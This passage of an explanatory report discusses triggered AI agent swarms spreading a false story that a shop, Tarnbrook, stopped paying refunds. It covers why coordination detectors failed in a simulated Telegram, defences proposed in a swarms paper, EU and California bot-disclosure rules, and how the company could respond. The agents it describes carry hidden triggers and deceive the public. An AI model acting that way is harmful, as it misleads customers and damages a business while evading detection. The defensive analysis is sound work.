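The researchers also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram whose ordinary channels were language-model agents. The detector that compared meanings failed there because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones. It may also fail on real platforms if most people start to write their posts with the same few models.

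In two runs, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 simulated channels that had repeated a campaign's story after reading it as members of the campaign. However, it flagged more than half of all ordinary channels, so it would have flagged about eight of the 15 by chance. This is weak evidence that repeating a story gets a channel flagged, but the problem is plausible. A customer who repeats the refund story resembles the agents that started it, and their earlier activity may be the only way to tell them apart.

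### The proposals in the AI swarms paper

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) proposes defences against large groups of agents that coordinate and adapt. In January 2026, UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* still described full-scale swarms as theoretical. By September, The New York Times was reporting influence campaigns run by agents.

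The proposal most relevant to a triggered agent is continuous monitoring for unusual coordination. It would include change-point analysis, which looks for the moment a shift occurs in measurements such as the number of accounts discussing Tarnbrook's refunds. This would suit a sudden activation well, but the system would have to monitor everybody's posts all the time, and a government could use it to find protesters. Schroeder and colleagues therefore call for independent audits, public reporting and an explicit democratic mandate.

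The paper also suggests optional "AI shields", programs on a user's own device that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. Scoring posts on the device would protect the user's privacy, but other people's shields could still label a real customer's complaint as probable manipulation. According to the paper, platforms and users are likely to mistake some people for bots, and others are likely to make false accusations deliberately.

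Requiring stronger proof that a person is behind an account reduces anonymity the most. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that millions of people have no formal identity documents, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that hackers can take over verified accounts. A Tarnbrook employee who knew that the company had stopped paying refunds might be afraid to say so under a verified name. The check also wouldn't stop the shopping account if its owner is honest, because the owner could pass it and keep running the same adapter.

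Another proposal is to test detectors against simulated swarms before elections. The Telegram experiment is a reason for caution, because a detector that found loud campaigns in real data failed in the simulation. Such a test is informative only if the simulated population is as varied as the real one.

The paper's other ideas include a UN-backed observatory that would publish verified incidents, and clearly labelled defensive agents that would post warnings or corrections. These are meant to protect elections and public debate. An observatory that ranks incidents by civic harm would probably not give high priority to an attack on a homeware shop.

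### Rules on disclosing bots

The European Union's transparency rules for AI have applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a system designed to interact directly with people to make sure those people know the system is an AI, unless that is obvious. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that the EU deferred a separate duty to mark AI-generated content until 2 December 2026 for generative systems that were already on the market.

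The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which systems the rules cover. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the first duty can apply to AI agents but not to automation without AI. The keyword bots of 2022 would therefore probably fall outside it. The duty rests with the provider, which may not be the company that runs the account.

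California's rule is older and narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes a 2018 law that bans bots from posing as people to influence a sale or an election. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. It also discusses a bill to widen the law, which a committee held back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The summary of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), a customer service chatbot law that the governor approved in September 2026, still describes the 2018 rule.

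It is unclear whether the 2018 law would cover the refund story, because the law concerns bots that encourage a purchase or sale and the story discourages people from buying. A court might apply the law if a rival's bot told customers to shop elsewhere.

Neither set of rules would reveal a trigger. A dishonest operator could ignore them, and even if an honest one labeled the shopping account as a bot, the account would still spread the story in November. But disclosure rules may help, because a platform can more easily show that an account has hidden its automation than that a claim about a shop's refunds is false.

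### What Tarnbrook could do

The company's most useful step comes before any attack. It should record how many posts normally mention its refunds, how many different accounts write them, and how many customers ask about refunds or cancel orders. Suppose the normal number is 16 posts a day, with a standard deviation of 6. A day with 70 posts would be:

$$
z = \frac{70 - 16}{6} = 9
$$

A spike nine standard deviations above normal is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack. Tarnbrook should compare November with earlier Novembers, because sales bring more refund questions. It should also check that its refund system is working, because if a payment provider failed that morning, the customers' complaints are true.

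Once the company has ruled that out, it should save the evidence quickly, since accounts can delete posts or disappear. It should record each post's address, the account's name and identification number, the exact time, and the whole conversation around the post, rather than rely on a screenshot. The post just before the false reply matters most because it may contain the trigger. Tarnbrook should also save some of each account's earlier posts, which show what the account posted about before it changed.

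Tarnbrook should report all the accounts to the platform together. A single post saying that a shop has stopped paying refunds looks like an ordinary complaint, and a moderator can't quickly check it. If Tarnbrook sends a list of 60 accounts, the platform can check its own records to see whether they all first mentioned Tarnbrook within the same two hours. If the posts name a bot's operator, Tarnbrook should contact that person too. An honest operator can stop the account at once and has the logs and the adapter.

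A public correction should be specific enough to check. "We paid 412 refunds last week, and here is how to claim one" is more useful than a statement that the company takes misinformation seriously. The company should post the correction on its website and official accounts, where worried customers will look, and give customer service staff the same wording. The correction shouldn't call everyone who repeated the story a bot, because some of them are customers.

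Tarnbrook should not quote the suspected trigger in public, since that could activate more agents. If the trigger is the topic of its refunds, a correction could also activate them, so the company may want to restrict replies to the correction.

Whether to publish a correction widely depends on how far the story has spread. If 500 people have seen it and Tarnbrook has 200,000 followers, an announcement to all of them would introduce the rumour to far more people than the bots did. Answering the people who ask may be enough. If refund enquiries and cancellations are rising across the country, the company should correct the story everywhere and keep counting both. Customers may still be cancelling orders because of the rumour after the accounts have stopped and posts have returned to 16 a day.
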